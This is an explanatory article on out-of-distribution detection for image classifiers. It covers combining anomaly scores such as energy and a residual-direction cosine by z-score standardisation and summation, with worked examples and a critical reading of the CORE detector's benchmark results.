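# Combining anomaly scores by z-score standardisation and summation in out-of-distribution detection

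## What is an anomaly score, and why combine several?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. An image classifier with a hundred classes assigns one of them to any picture, including an X-ray or a page of handwriting, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each input a single number, called an anomaly score. If the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the input.

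Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores. A simple way to combine two of them is to put both on a common scale, usually by subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then add them. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) build a detector this way in *CORE* and describe the sum as having "OR semantics", meaning that an anomaly in either score is enough to trigger detection. What the two scores measure and where they go wrong determine how far that description holds and when the sum outperforms the better score alone.

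### From image to alarm

A classifier of this kind first uses a deep network to turn the image $x$ into a feature vector $z$, a list of numbers (512 in the ResNet-18 that Yang and colleagues use, 2,048 in their ResNet-50). A final linear layer then multiplies $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give the logits $\ell = Wz$, one number per class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{\ell_c}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$.

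A post-hoc detector leaves the network unchanged and computes its score from the features, the logits or both. Developers set the threshold using in-distribution (ID) data, inputs from the same distribution as the training data, because they rarely know which OOD inputs to expect. They often choose a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

The sign convention varies between papers. Many, including *CORE*, define a confidence score that is high for normal inputs and flag an input when its score is low. Below, a higher score always means a more anomalous input, so the formulas for maximum softmax probability, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance reverse the sign used in the original papers.

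### Four base scores

The oldest of the four is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). As an anomaly score it is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c .$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how unsure the classifier is about the label, not how unusual the input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. An airplane may share whatever feature the network uses to separate the two animals. The network then confidently labels it "cat" or "dog", so MSP misses it. MSP also flags a blurred photograph that could be either animal, even though the photograph is in-distribution.

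The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits before softmax has rescaled them:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c} .$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 2, 2) and (5, −3, −3) give identical probabilities, with the top class at 99.9%, but their energies are about −10 and −5. The overall level of the logits is informative because training tends to raise it for familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues compare a photograph from CIFAR-10, the dataset they trained their network on, with a photograph of a house number from SVHN. The top probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

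Energy does not always work better than MSP, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) rewrites both scores as the largest logit plus or minus a term in the other logits. Energy uses the plus sign and MSP the minus sign, and which sign works better depends on the network. An OOD input that produces one large logit also looks normal under both scores.

Feature-based scores measure distance instead. For the k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one, store the vectors of the training images, and take the distance from the new vector to its $k$-th closest stored vector:

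$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \bar z = z/\lVert z \rVert .$$

The scaling matters a great deal because ID features tend to be longer than OOD features. Without it, two ID images can be far apart merely because their vectors are long. The KNN score requires no assumptions about the shape of the data, but the stored examples must cover the data well. It can also suffer from hubness, a high-dimensional effect in which a few stored points become the nearest neighbours of many others and make OOD inputs look deceptively close.

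The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the stored examples with a summary. It needs the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c) .$$

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, with each direction measured in units of its normal spread. A deviation along a direction in which training features hardly vary adds a lot to this distance. The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, but the features of Sun and colleagues' own networks failed a normality test. *MahaVar* (2026) credits Müller and Hein with scaling the features to length one before computing the distance, which makes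 them fit the assumption better.

Neither distance helps when the network maps an unfamiliar object onto familiar features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, and their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis score ranked dogs above ID images only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Logits are computed from the features, so a logit score cannot recover information that the features lack.

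### Measuring a detector

Nearly all the evidence is reported using two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is called a false positive rate because ID is by convention the positive class, so an accepted OOD input is a false positive.

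Benchmarks also split OOD inputs into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For a classifier trained on it, Yang and colleagues follow the OpenOOD benchmark in treating CIFAR-10 (similar photographs, different classes) as near-OOD and handwritten digits as far-OOD.

Suppose twenty ID images have anomaly scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Two near-OOD images score 12.5 and 18.5, and three far-OOD images score 19.5, 25 and 30. There are 100 pairs of one OOD and one ID image, and the OOD image has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 89 of them, so AUROC is 89%. A threshold that accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images is just above 19. Two of the five OOD images fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%.

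The detector performs much better on the far images, where its AUROC is 98.3% and its FPR95 is 0%, than on the near images, where its AUROC is 75% and its FPR95 is 100%. A change in one image's score can also affect the two measures by very different amounts. If the near image that scored 18.5 had scored 19.5, the overall AUROC would have risen by one percentage point, to 90%, while FPR95 would have halved to 20%.

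AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand does not change it. A researcher who studies one detector at a time can therefore ignore the units of its scores, but the units matter when two detectors' scores are added.

### No single score wins everywhere

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared three scores on sixteen pairs of ID and OOD datasets: MSP, the Mahalanobis score and ODIN, which refines MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly perturbing the input. None was inherently better than the others.

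Yang and colleagues ran a wider and more recent comparison of 16 existing detectors on five combinations of network and ID dataset, each against eight OOD datasets. Three networks are convolutional (ResNet-18, WideResNet and ResNet-50) and two are transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B). ImageNet, the larger ID dataset, has 1,000 classes. The table gives average AUROC in per cent for six of the detectors. "Normalised Mahalanobis" is the variant with features scaled to length one. ASH sets the smaller feature values to zero and then recomputes the logits.

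| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| KNN | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |

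KNN scores 81.5% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 but only 44.8% with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and ASH falls from 80.8% to 36.8% between the same two setups. Both ImageNet results are worse than guessing (50%), which means that on average the two methods rate the OOD images as more normal than the ID ones.

ASH's sharp drop in performance on transformers seems well supported. Yang and colleagues explain that ASH relies on most feature values being near zero, which is true in many convolutional networks but not in transformers. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, found the same pattern in a separate benchmark, where ASH reached an overall AUROC of 88.7% on ResNet-50 and 52.2% on ViT-B/16.

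The KNN figure is more doubtful. The comparison changes the network, the ID dataset, the OOD datasets and the calibration set, which is the ID examples a detector uses to compute its statistics or, for KNN, stores as neighbours. Every detector had the full training set of 50,000 images on CIFAR-100, but only about 1% of the training data on ImageNet, or about 13 images per class. With the full ImageNet training set, KNN on ViT-B/16 recovers to 77.8%, within four points of its ResNet-18 result. Oddly, 10% of the data gave 37.0%, worse than 1%.

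KNN can also work with a small sample. When Sun and colleagues cut their ImageNet data to 1% on a ResNet-50 and reduced $k$ in proportion, from 1,000 to 10, AUROC was 84.6%, against 84.4% with all the data. *CORE* does not report the $k$ used for its KNN baseline, so a value that did not suit the sample size may have contributed to the poor result, though this is a guess. Shin and Kim got 84.0% from KNN on ViT-B/16, which shows that the method can work on a vision transformer. The 44.8% is therefore better evidence that KNN is fragile under a lean setup than that it is fundamentally unsuited to vision transformers.

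Some detectors are less erratic. Normalised Mahalanobis never averages below 80.9% in the table, and someone who had to pick one score blind could do much worse. But its averages hide large swings between OOD datasets. On ResNet-50 it reaches 95.3% on ImageNet-O and 59.0% on SSB-hard, both near-OOD sets, while energy gets 75.0% and 70.3%. On the far-OOD sets, normalised Mahalanobis is likewise well ahead on textures (98.6% to 84.9%) but well behind on photographs of places (73.6% to 82.1%). Which of the two is the better detector depends on the kind of OOD data it encounters, which nobody knows in advance.

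If one score misses OOD inputs that another detects, a detector that uses both should catch more. Lee and colleagues did something similar in 2018, when they computed a Mahalanobis score at many layers of one network and added the scores using weights fitted on validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, FPR95 fell from 45.5% for the last layer alone to 8.6%.

Li and colleagues argue that combining feature and logit scores doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that a classifier has no reason to learn what distinguishes its own classes from everything else. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features, an advantage no real detector has, and even it could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets. They treat this classifier as an upper limit, but it is not quite one, because distance scores produce curved boundaries. A combination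 can help with an input that at least one of its scores ranks as unusual, but not with a dog image whose features fall among those of cats.

### The recipe

The standardised sum takes four steps.

1. Orient the signs. Every score must rise as inputs become more anomalous, so MSP and other confidence scores get a minus sign.
2. Standardise. Compute the mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each score on ID data, and convert the score to a z-score, $(s_i(x) - m_i)/\sigma_i$.
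3. Add the z-scores, with equal weights unless there is a reason to trust one score more.
4. Set a threshold on the sum, again from ID data, and raise the alarm for any input above it.

Suppose ID images have a mean energy of −11 with a standard deviation of 2, and a mean KNN distance of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An image with an energy of −7 and a distance of 0.65 then has z-scores of 2.0 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5. If the threshold is 2.3, chosen so that 95% of ID images score below it, the detector flags the image as OOD.

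## How does a standardised sum work in a real detector?

Yang and colleagues' post-hoc detector, *CORE* (short for "confidence" and "residual"), applies these four steps to two scores computed from the same feature vector. The confidence score is the energy. The membership score measures how closely the direction of the rest of the feature vector matches its usual direction for images of the predicted class.

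### Splitting the feature vector

Suppose the classifier predicts class $\hat y$ for an image with feature vector $z$. The row of $W$ that belongs to this class is its weight vector $w_{\hat y}$, and the top logit is the dot product $w_{\hat y}^\top z$. *CORE* splits $z$ into a part parallel to the weight vector and a residual at right angles to it:

$$z_\parallel = \frac{w_{\hat y}^\top z}{\lVert w_{\hat y} \rVert^2}\, w_{\hat y}, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel .$$

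The dot product of $w_{\hat y}$ with $z_\perp$ is zero, so the residual has no effect on the top logit. An image with a completely unfamiliar residual can get the same top logit as an ordinary training image. In a ResNet-18 with 512 features, the parallel part occupies one dimension and the residual the other 511, so an image can be unfamiliar in many ways that don't affect the top logit.

The predicted class's logit does not depend on the residual, but the other 99 logits of a CIFAR-100 classifier depend on both the residual and the parallel part. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the residual as something the classifier discards. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its weight vectors can span the whole feature space, and every part of $z$ may affect at least one logit.

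The earlier *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* comes closer to isolating what the whole classifier does not use. It applies a singular value decomposition to the full weight matrix to separate the feature components that contribute most to the output from those that contribute least. The low-contribution components distinguished ID from far-OOD inputs better than the raw features did. *CORE* also looks for evidence that the classifier makes little use of, but it defines the residual relative to one class at a time and compares the residual's direction with that class's average.

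### Two scores from one vector

For each class $c$, *CORE* computes a mean residual direction $\mu_\perp^{(c)}$ from training images that the network classifies correctly. The membership score of a new image, with the sign reversed so that higher means more anomalous, is

$$s_{\text{mem}}(x) = -\cos\!\big(z_\perp, \mu_\perp^{(\hat y)}\big) = -\frac{z_\perp^\top \mu_\perp^{(\hat y)}}{\lVert z_\perp \rVert\, \lVert \mu_\perp^{(\hat y)} \rVert} .$$

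The cosine is 1 when the residual points exactly in the class's usual direction and 0 when the residual is perpendicular to that direction.

This only works if images of a class have residuals that point in similar directions. Yang and colleagues expect this because of neural collapse, in which features bunch tightly around their class mean late in training. To check, they compared the average cosine of ID and OOD images. The ID average was higher in all five networks, by 0.048 to 0.086 in the convolutional ones, 0.267 in ViT-B/16 and 0.325 in Swin-B.

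However, the size of this gap is a poor predictor of how well the score detects OOD inputs. ResNet-50's gap is less than a third of ViT-B/16's, yet membership alone has a higher AUROC on ResNet-50 (84.3%) than on ViT-B/16 (82.3%). A small gap can still separate the groups if the cosines within each group vary little.

Energy and membership respond to different changes in the features. Halving every entry of $z$ halves the logits, which raises the energy without changing the cosine. Turning the residual away from the class's usual direction lowers the cosine but does not change the top logit.

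The separation is not complete, because energy depends on all the logits. Liu and colleagues describe it as a smooth approximation to the negative of a single dominant logit. With $C$ classes it always lies within $\log C$ of that value:

$$-\ell_{\hat y} - \log C \;\le\; s_{\text{energy}}(x) \;\le\; -\ell_{\hat y} .$$

If one logit is far above the rest, the energy is almost exactly $-\ell_{\hat y}$ and depends only on the parallel part. If several logits are close together, the residual affects the energy too.

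Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail approximately independently because the two parts are orthogonal. Orthogonality doesn't guarantee this, since an unusual image can still be unusual in both parts, and a deceptive one can look normal in both. Near-independence has to be measured, and the correlation between the scores on ID images ranges from 0.06 on Swin-B to 0.49 on WideResNet.

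The last step is the standardised sum:

$$s_{\text{CORE}}(x) = \frac{s_{\text{energy}}(x) - m_E}{\sigma_E} + \frac{s_{\text{mem}}(x) - m_M}{\sigma_M} .$$

The two means and two standard deviations come from the same ID training images as the class directions. Leaving out the standardisation lowers average AUROC by 2.8 points.

### One input, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A network has three features and three classes, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An OOD image produces the feature vector (8, 3, 4). Its logits are also 8, 3 and 4, so the classifier predicts class 1 with a probability of 97.6%. The energy is $-\log(e^8 + e^3 + e^4) = -8.02$.

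The parallel part is (8, 0, 0) and the residual is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose the residuals of class 1 point on average along (0, 1, 0). The cosine is then 3/5 = 0.60. With the ID means and standard deviations below, the z-scores are:

| Score | This image | ID mean | ID standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −8.02 | −9.00 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| Membership (negative cosine) | −0.60 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 3.00 |

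The sum is 3.49. If 95% of ID images have a sum below 2.3, the detector flags this one. A detector using energy alone would have accepted it, since its energy score is only half a standard deviation above the mean.

An ordinary ID image with features (8, 5, 0) has a residual of the same length as the OOD image's, but it points in the usual direction, so its cosine is 1.00 and its membership z-score is −1.00. Its energy is −8.05, almost the same as the OOD image's, so only the membership score differs much between the two. The sum for the ID image is about −0.5, and the detector accepts it.

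Energy is useful when the features are unusually small. An image with features (4, 1.5, 2), half as large as the first image's, has the same cosine of 0.60, but its energy rises to −4.20. Its energy z-score rises to 2.40, and the sum to 5.40.

### What each score contributes

Yang and colleagues tested each score alone and then the sum. The figures are average AUROC in per cent. The last column is the difference between the sum and the better component in that setting.

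| Setting | Energy alone | Membership alone | Standardised sum | Gain over the better component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 1.8 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 2.0 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 2.5 |
| Average | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 2.5 |

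The sum beats either score alone in all five settings, which is good evidence that each score adds something. The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Yang and colleagues highlight gains over energy of 4.7, 5.0 and 6.7 points on the three ImageNet networks, but energy is the weaker component there. Compared with the better component for each network, the sum gains 2.5 points on average. The benefit is larger for someone who doesn't know in advance which component to use, because energy is better on CIFAR-100 and membership is better on ImageNet.

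The sum's performance also depends on the confidence score. Replacing energy with the largest logit barely changes the average, at 84.8%. Replacing it with MSP lowers the average to 82.5% and shrinks the gain over the better component to between 0.4 and 1.0 points. MSP on its own is only 1.4 points worse than energy, so its standalone performance does not fully predict how well it works in the sum.

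Some losses also don't show in the averages over eight datasets. The sum has a higher AUROC than energy alone in 33 of the 40 combinations of network and OOD dataset, the same AUROC in one, and a lower AUROC in six. Five of the six losses are among the 13 near-OOD comparisons. The sixth, a drop of 0.3 points, is among the 27 far-OOD comparisons.

The clearest case of the second score doing harm is when Yang and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as OOD data for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Adding the membership score to energy lowers AUROC from 79.2% to 77.4% on ResNet-18 and from 78.7% to 76.9% on WideResNet. They acknowledge the weakness and explain that very similar classes share the same residual directions. A CIFAR-10 truck that the network labels "pickup truck" may have much the same residual as a real pickup. They report a shortfall of about two points against NNGuide, which combines energy with nearest-neighbour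 similarity. The comparison with energy is more informative, because energy is one of the two scores that *CORE* adds.

*CORE* also calls the problem inherent to any membership score that depends on the class, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Shin and Kim built a different class-specific distance, which raised near-OOD AUROC for every detector they added it to. They tested only ImageNet classifiers, so their result does not settle the CIFAR case. Even *CORE*'s own score helps with some near-OOD data, raising AUROC on SSB-hard from 79.1% to 83.1% with Swin-B.

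The FPR95 results are slightly less favourable. Compared with energy alone, the sum lowers FPR95 by 3.5 to 16.5 points in four settings. On ViT-B/16, FPR95 rises from 60.7% to 61.8%, even though AUROC improves by five points. On that model, the sum ranks the images better overall but lets slightly more OOD images past the threshold a developer would probably use.

### Against sixteen other detectors

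*CORE* has the highest average AUROC of the 17 detectors compared and ranks first in three of the five settings. The table compares it with the best other detector on each measure. A lower FPR95 is better.

| Setting | *CORE* AUROC | Best rival AUROC | *CORE* FPR95 | Best rival FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 82.1 | 87.7 (ComboOOD) | 73.0 | 48.6 (ComboOOD) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 85.1 (ComboOOD) | 72.9 | 50.7 (ComboOOD) |
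| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 86.7 | 86.7 (SCALE) | 51.2 | 49.9 (ReAct) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 84.3 | 84.1 (normalised Mahalanobis) | 61.8 | 57.7 (ReAct) |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 90.7 | 89.6 (ViM) | 37.2 | 41.4 (ReAct) |
| Average | 84.9 | 83.6 (normalised Mahalanobis) | 59.2 | 58.7 (ComboOOD) |

SCALE and ReAct alter the feature values before recomputing the logits. ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mainly vary.

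*CORE* ranks first in three settings, but only its Swin-B win is clear. Swin-B is also the only setting where it has the lowest FPR95. In the published ResNet-50 results, *CORE* averages 86.68% across the eight datasets and SCALE averages 86.66%, which is effectively a tie. On ViT-B/16, *CORE* leads by 0.2 points. Yang and colleagues used one pretrained network per setting, so we can't tell whether such a small lead would survive retraining.

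The claim that *CORE* never fails badly has better support. Its lowest average in any setting is 80.8%, while ComboOOD drops to 71.2% on ViT-B/16 and SCALE to 71.0%. These are still the developers' own figures, and Shin and Kim's benchmark of 18 detectors does not include *CORE*, so it provides no independent check.

The rival that wins both CIFAR-100 settings is also a sum. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add a nearest-neighbour term and a Mahalanobis term with equal weights but without z-scores. With the sign reversed and a constant dropped, their score is

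$$s_{\text{Combo}}(x) = \sqrt{n}\,\log d_{\text{KNN}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\text{Maha}}(x)^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of features. In their best version, the two distances come from different features. The nearest-neighbour distance uses the last layer, as usual, while the Mahalanobis distance uses the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer throughout the network.

That second source of information probably explains ComboOOD's lead over *CORE*, which uses only the last layer and so cannot use anything the network has lost by then. On ResNet-18, ComboOOD is 13 points ahead of *CORE* on two sets of scene photographs (LSUN and iSUN) and eight points ahead on house numbers, but within two points of it on both near-OOD sets.

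Yang and colleagues instead say that ComboOOD's Mahalanobis component performs at chance on this network and adds only noise. This is hard to reconcile with the results that Rajasekaran and colleagues report for house numbers, again with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 98.8% for their Mahalanobis component alone, 84.2% for nearest neighbours and 97.7% for the sum. Adding noise to the nearest-neighbour score could not have raised the AUROC by 13 points.

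### Calibration data and cost

The ImageNet figures above for *CORE* use a 1% calibration set. Using the full training set instead raises AUROC only slightly, from 86.7% to 87.5% on ResNet-50, from 84.3% to 85.1% on ViT-B/16 and from 90.7% to 91.0% on Swin-B.

Yang and colleagues attribute this stability to *CORE* estimating only a single direction per class, whereas Mahalanobis methods must fit a large covariance matrix. The explanation is reasonable, but *CORE* is not unusually stable by this measure. ViM also changes by at most 0.8 points between 1% and 100%, and normalised Mahalanobis by at most 1.4. KNN and ComboOOD perform much worse with a small sample. Both store training features to search for neighbours, but that alone can't explain the drop, because NNGuide does too and changes by at most 1.3 points.

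*CORE*'s first place on average AUROC depends on calibrating with only 1% of the ImageNet training set. With the full set, ComboOOD improves from 76.7% to 82.4% on ResNet-50, from 71.2% to 83.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 81.7% to 89.9% on Swin-B. When all five settings use full calibration data, as the CIFAR-100 results already did, ComboOOD averages 85.8% and *CORE* 85.3%. With 10% of the ImageNet data, ComboOOD is still slightly ahead, at 85.6% to 85.3%. On ImageNet alone, *CORE* leads regardless of the budget, since its average over the three networks with 1% of the data is 87.2%, higher than any rival tested at all three budgets achieves with 100%.

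Decisions about individual images can also be unstable even when the average is stable. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, repeatedly resampled the ID examples used to fit a detector and measured how much each input's score changed. Their detector used the distance to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty based on the distance to the overall mean. The scores changed by an amount roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class. They did not test *CORE*, but its class directions are also averages, so a similar rule probably applies. If so, going from about 1,300 images per class to 13 would make the error in each direction about ten times larger. This could change the verdict for images close to the threshold, but not for those far from it.

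*CORE* takes little computation to run. Once the network has produced the features and logits, each image requires two dot products, a vector subtraction and two z-scores. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, Yang and colleagues measured a scoring time of less than 0.001 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.34 milliseconds for KNN. Computing the class directions and the four constants took less than 0.02 seconds.

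The saving in memory is larger. *CORE* stores one direction of 2,048 numbers for each of 1,000 classes, about 8 MB. KNN needs 105 MB to store features for 1% of the training images and roughly 10 GB for all of them. ComboOOD needs the same neighbour index, plus a covariance matrix and access to every activation layer in the network. The full-data version that outperforms *CORE* on average therefore needs over a thousand times as much storage as *CORE*.

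## Why standardise the scores, and on which data?

*CORE* adds an energy to a cosine. In the networks that Yang and colleagues tested, the energy typically ranges from 5 to 30 before the change of sign, while a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. Without a common scale, the energy could largely determine the total. Z-scores put the two on a common scale, but each requires a mean and a standard deviation, which depend on the images the developer measures.

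### The weights hidden in a raw sum

Rearranging the definition of a z-score gives $s_i = m_i + \sigma_i z_i$, so the raw sum of two scores is

$$s_1 + s_2 = \sigma_1 z_1 + \sigma_2 z_2 + (m_1 + m_2).$$

Summing the raw scores ranks images in the same order as a weighted sum of their z-scores, with the standard deviations as weights, because the means add the same constant to every image. If the standard deviations are 3 and 0.1, the first z-score gets 30 times the weight of the second.

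Leaving out the constant, an ID image one standard deviation above the mean on the first score and at the mean on the second has a raw sum of 3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.0. An OOD image half a standard deviation above the mean on the first score and three above it on the second has a raw sum of 3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.8. The raw sum therefore ranks the ID image as more anomalous. The standardised sums are 1.0 for the ID image and 3.5 for the OOD image, so standardising ranks them correctly.

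Standardising leaves each score's own AUROC unchanged, as Shin and Kim point out, but it changes the AUROC of the sum. Suppose two scores are independent and normally distributed, and each has the same standard deviation on ID and OOD images but a mean one standard deviation higher on OOD images. Either score alone has an AUROC of 76.0%. If the two scores' standard deviations are 3 and 0.1, adding the raw scores gives 76.7%, while adding the z-scores gives 84.1%.

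Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, warn that the larger scores in a raw sum can overwhelm the smaller ones, whether or not the larger ones are more informative. Strictly, a score's influence on the ranking depends on its spread, not its size. A score that always lies between 999.9 and 1,000.1 adds a large number to every sum but hardly affects the ranking.

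A raw sum can still work well if the weights implied by the scores' scales happen to suit the data, as they do for ComboOOD on CIFAR-100. Standardising gives the scores equal weights instead, which may not be the best choice either.

Standardisation also gives a clear meaning to any weight the developer chooses. Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, adds their class-specific distance, with a fixed weight of 0.5, to the score of each of 18 detectors. Because both terms are z-scores, one standard deviation of the distance counts half as much as one standard deviation of the detector's score. With raw scores, the effect of the same weight would depend on each detector's scale.

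### What standardising adds in *CORE*

Yang and colleagues tested their sum with raw scores, with z-scores and with min-max scaling, which maps the lowest calibration value to 0 and the highest to 1. The figures are average AUROC in per cent, with energy alone for comparison.

| Setting | Energy alone | Raw sum | Min-max sum | Z-score sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
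| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 82.3 | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| Average | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

On the three convolutional networks, the raw sum is within 0.3 points of energy alone, as expected from the algebra when the energy has a much larger standard deviation than the cosine.

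The transformers don't fit this pattern. The raw sum beats energy by 3.0 and 4.1 points on them, so the cosine must influence the result even without scaling. One likely reason is that cosines vary more in these networks, where the average gap between ID and OOD cosines is at least three times as large as in the convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues don't report the standard deviations, which would settle the question.

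Even so, adding energy to the membership score without scaling never beats the membership score alone on ImageNet. The raw sum ties on ViT-B/16 and is worse by 0.1 points on Swin-B and 2.0 points on ResNet-50. The standardised sum beats the membership score on all three networks.

Scaling the scores matters far more than the choice of scaling method. Z-score standardisation beats min-max scaling by 0.2 points on average, but min-max is 0.1 points better on ResNet-50. These differences are too small to favour either method.

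The weights don't need to be exact either. When Yang and colleagues varied the weights on the two z-scores, average AUROC stayed between 84.1% and 84.9% for all splits from 30:70 to 70:30. It fell by 2.4 points at the most extreme splits they tried, 10:90 and 90:10. An error of a factor of two in a standard deviation could therefore lower average AUROC by less than a point, but an error of a factor of 30 could lower it considerably more.

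### Why the statistics come from ID data

Developers often have only ID data. Even those who have some OOD examples should not pool them with the ID data to compute the means and standard deviations.

Suppose score A has a mean of 0 on ID images and 4 on OOD images, while score B has the same distribution on both. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If one image in ten in the pooled sample is OOD, the gap between the groups raises A's standard deviation to 1.56, while B's stays at 1. Dividing by the pooled values gives A only 64% of B's weight, so pooling reduces the weight of a score that separates the groups well. Pooling also raises A's mean to 0.4. Together, these changes give a typical OOD image a z-score of 2.3 on A, compared with 4 when A is standardised on ID data alone.

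OOD examples are more useful for choosing the weights directly. A classifier trained to separate ID from OOD examples can learn a weight for each score, so the scores' units no longer matter. However, the weights may suit the anomalies in the sample but not those that turn up later.

Errors in the standard deviations matter more than errors in the means. An error in a standard deviation changes the weights of the scores in the sum, so it can change the ranking. An error in a mean shifts every sum by the same constant, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the developer then sets the threshold on the sums of new ID images, the threshold shifts by the same amount and the error cancels out.

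### Training images or held-out images?

*CORE* computes its means and standard deviations from training images, while PLUS uses validation images, which were not used to train the network. The choice matters because a detector can score a training image as more normal than a new image from the same distribution.

Part of the difference comes from the network. Training raises the logit of the correct class on the training images, so the network is often more confident about them than about new ones. The energies of the training images can then be lower and less spread out. If the energy has a standard deviation of 1.5 on training images and 2.0 on new ones, dividing by 1.5 gives the energy a third more weight than intended.

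The detector's stored data can cause a further difference, because a KNN detector that looks up the nearest neighbour of a stored training image finds the image itself, at a distance of zero. With $k = 1$, every stored image therefore gets a distance of zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. With $k = 1{,}000$, the self-match only means that the detector uses the distance to the 999th nearest other image instead of the 1,000th, which makes almost no difference.

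One of the scores that Reehorst and Schniter combine is an image's cosine similarity to the most similar training image, and they calibrate it on the training set. If their formulas are taken literally, every training image is matched with itself at a similarity of 1, so practically every new image scores below the whole calibration set. Their detectors work well, so their code presumably avoids the self-match, but someone implementing the method from the formulas could easily make this mistake.

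*CORE* has a milder version of the problem. Each calibration image contributes to the average direction of its class, and Yang and colleagues then measure its cosine with that same average. A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a class has $n$ calibration images, their residuals have length one, and each has a cosine of $c$ with the true class direction but is otherwise unrelated to the others. The expected cosines with the estimated direction are approximately

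$$\text{calibration image: } r = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c^2}{n}}, \qquad \text{new image: } \frac{c^2}{r}.$$

If $c$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 13, as in *CORE*'s ImageNet settings, calibration images average 0.40 and new ID images about 0.23. With 1,300 images per class, both average 0.30.

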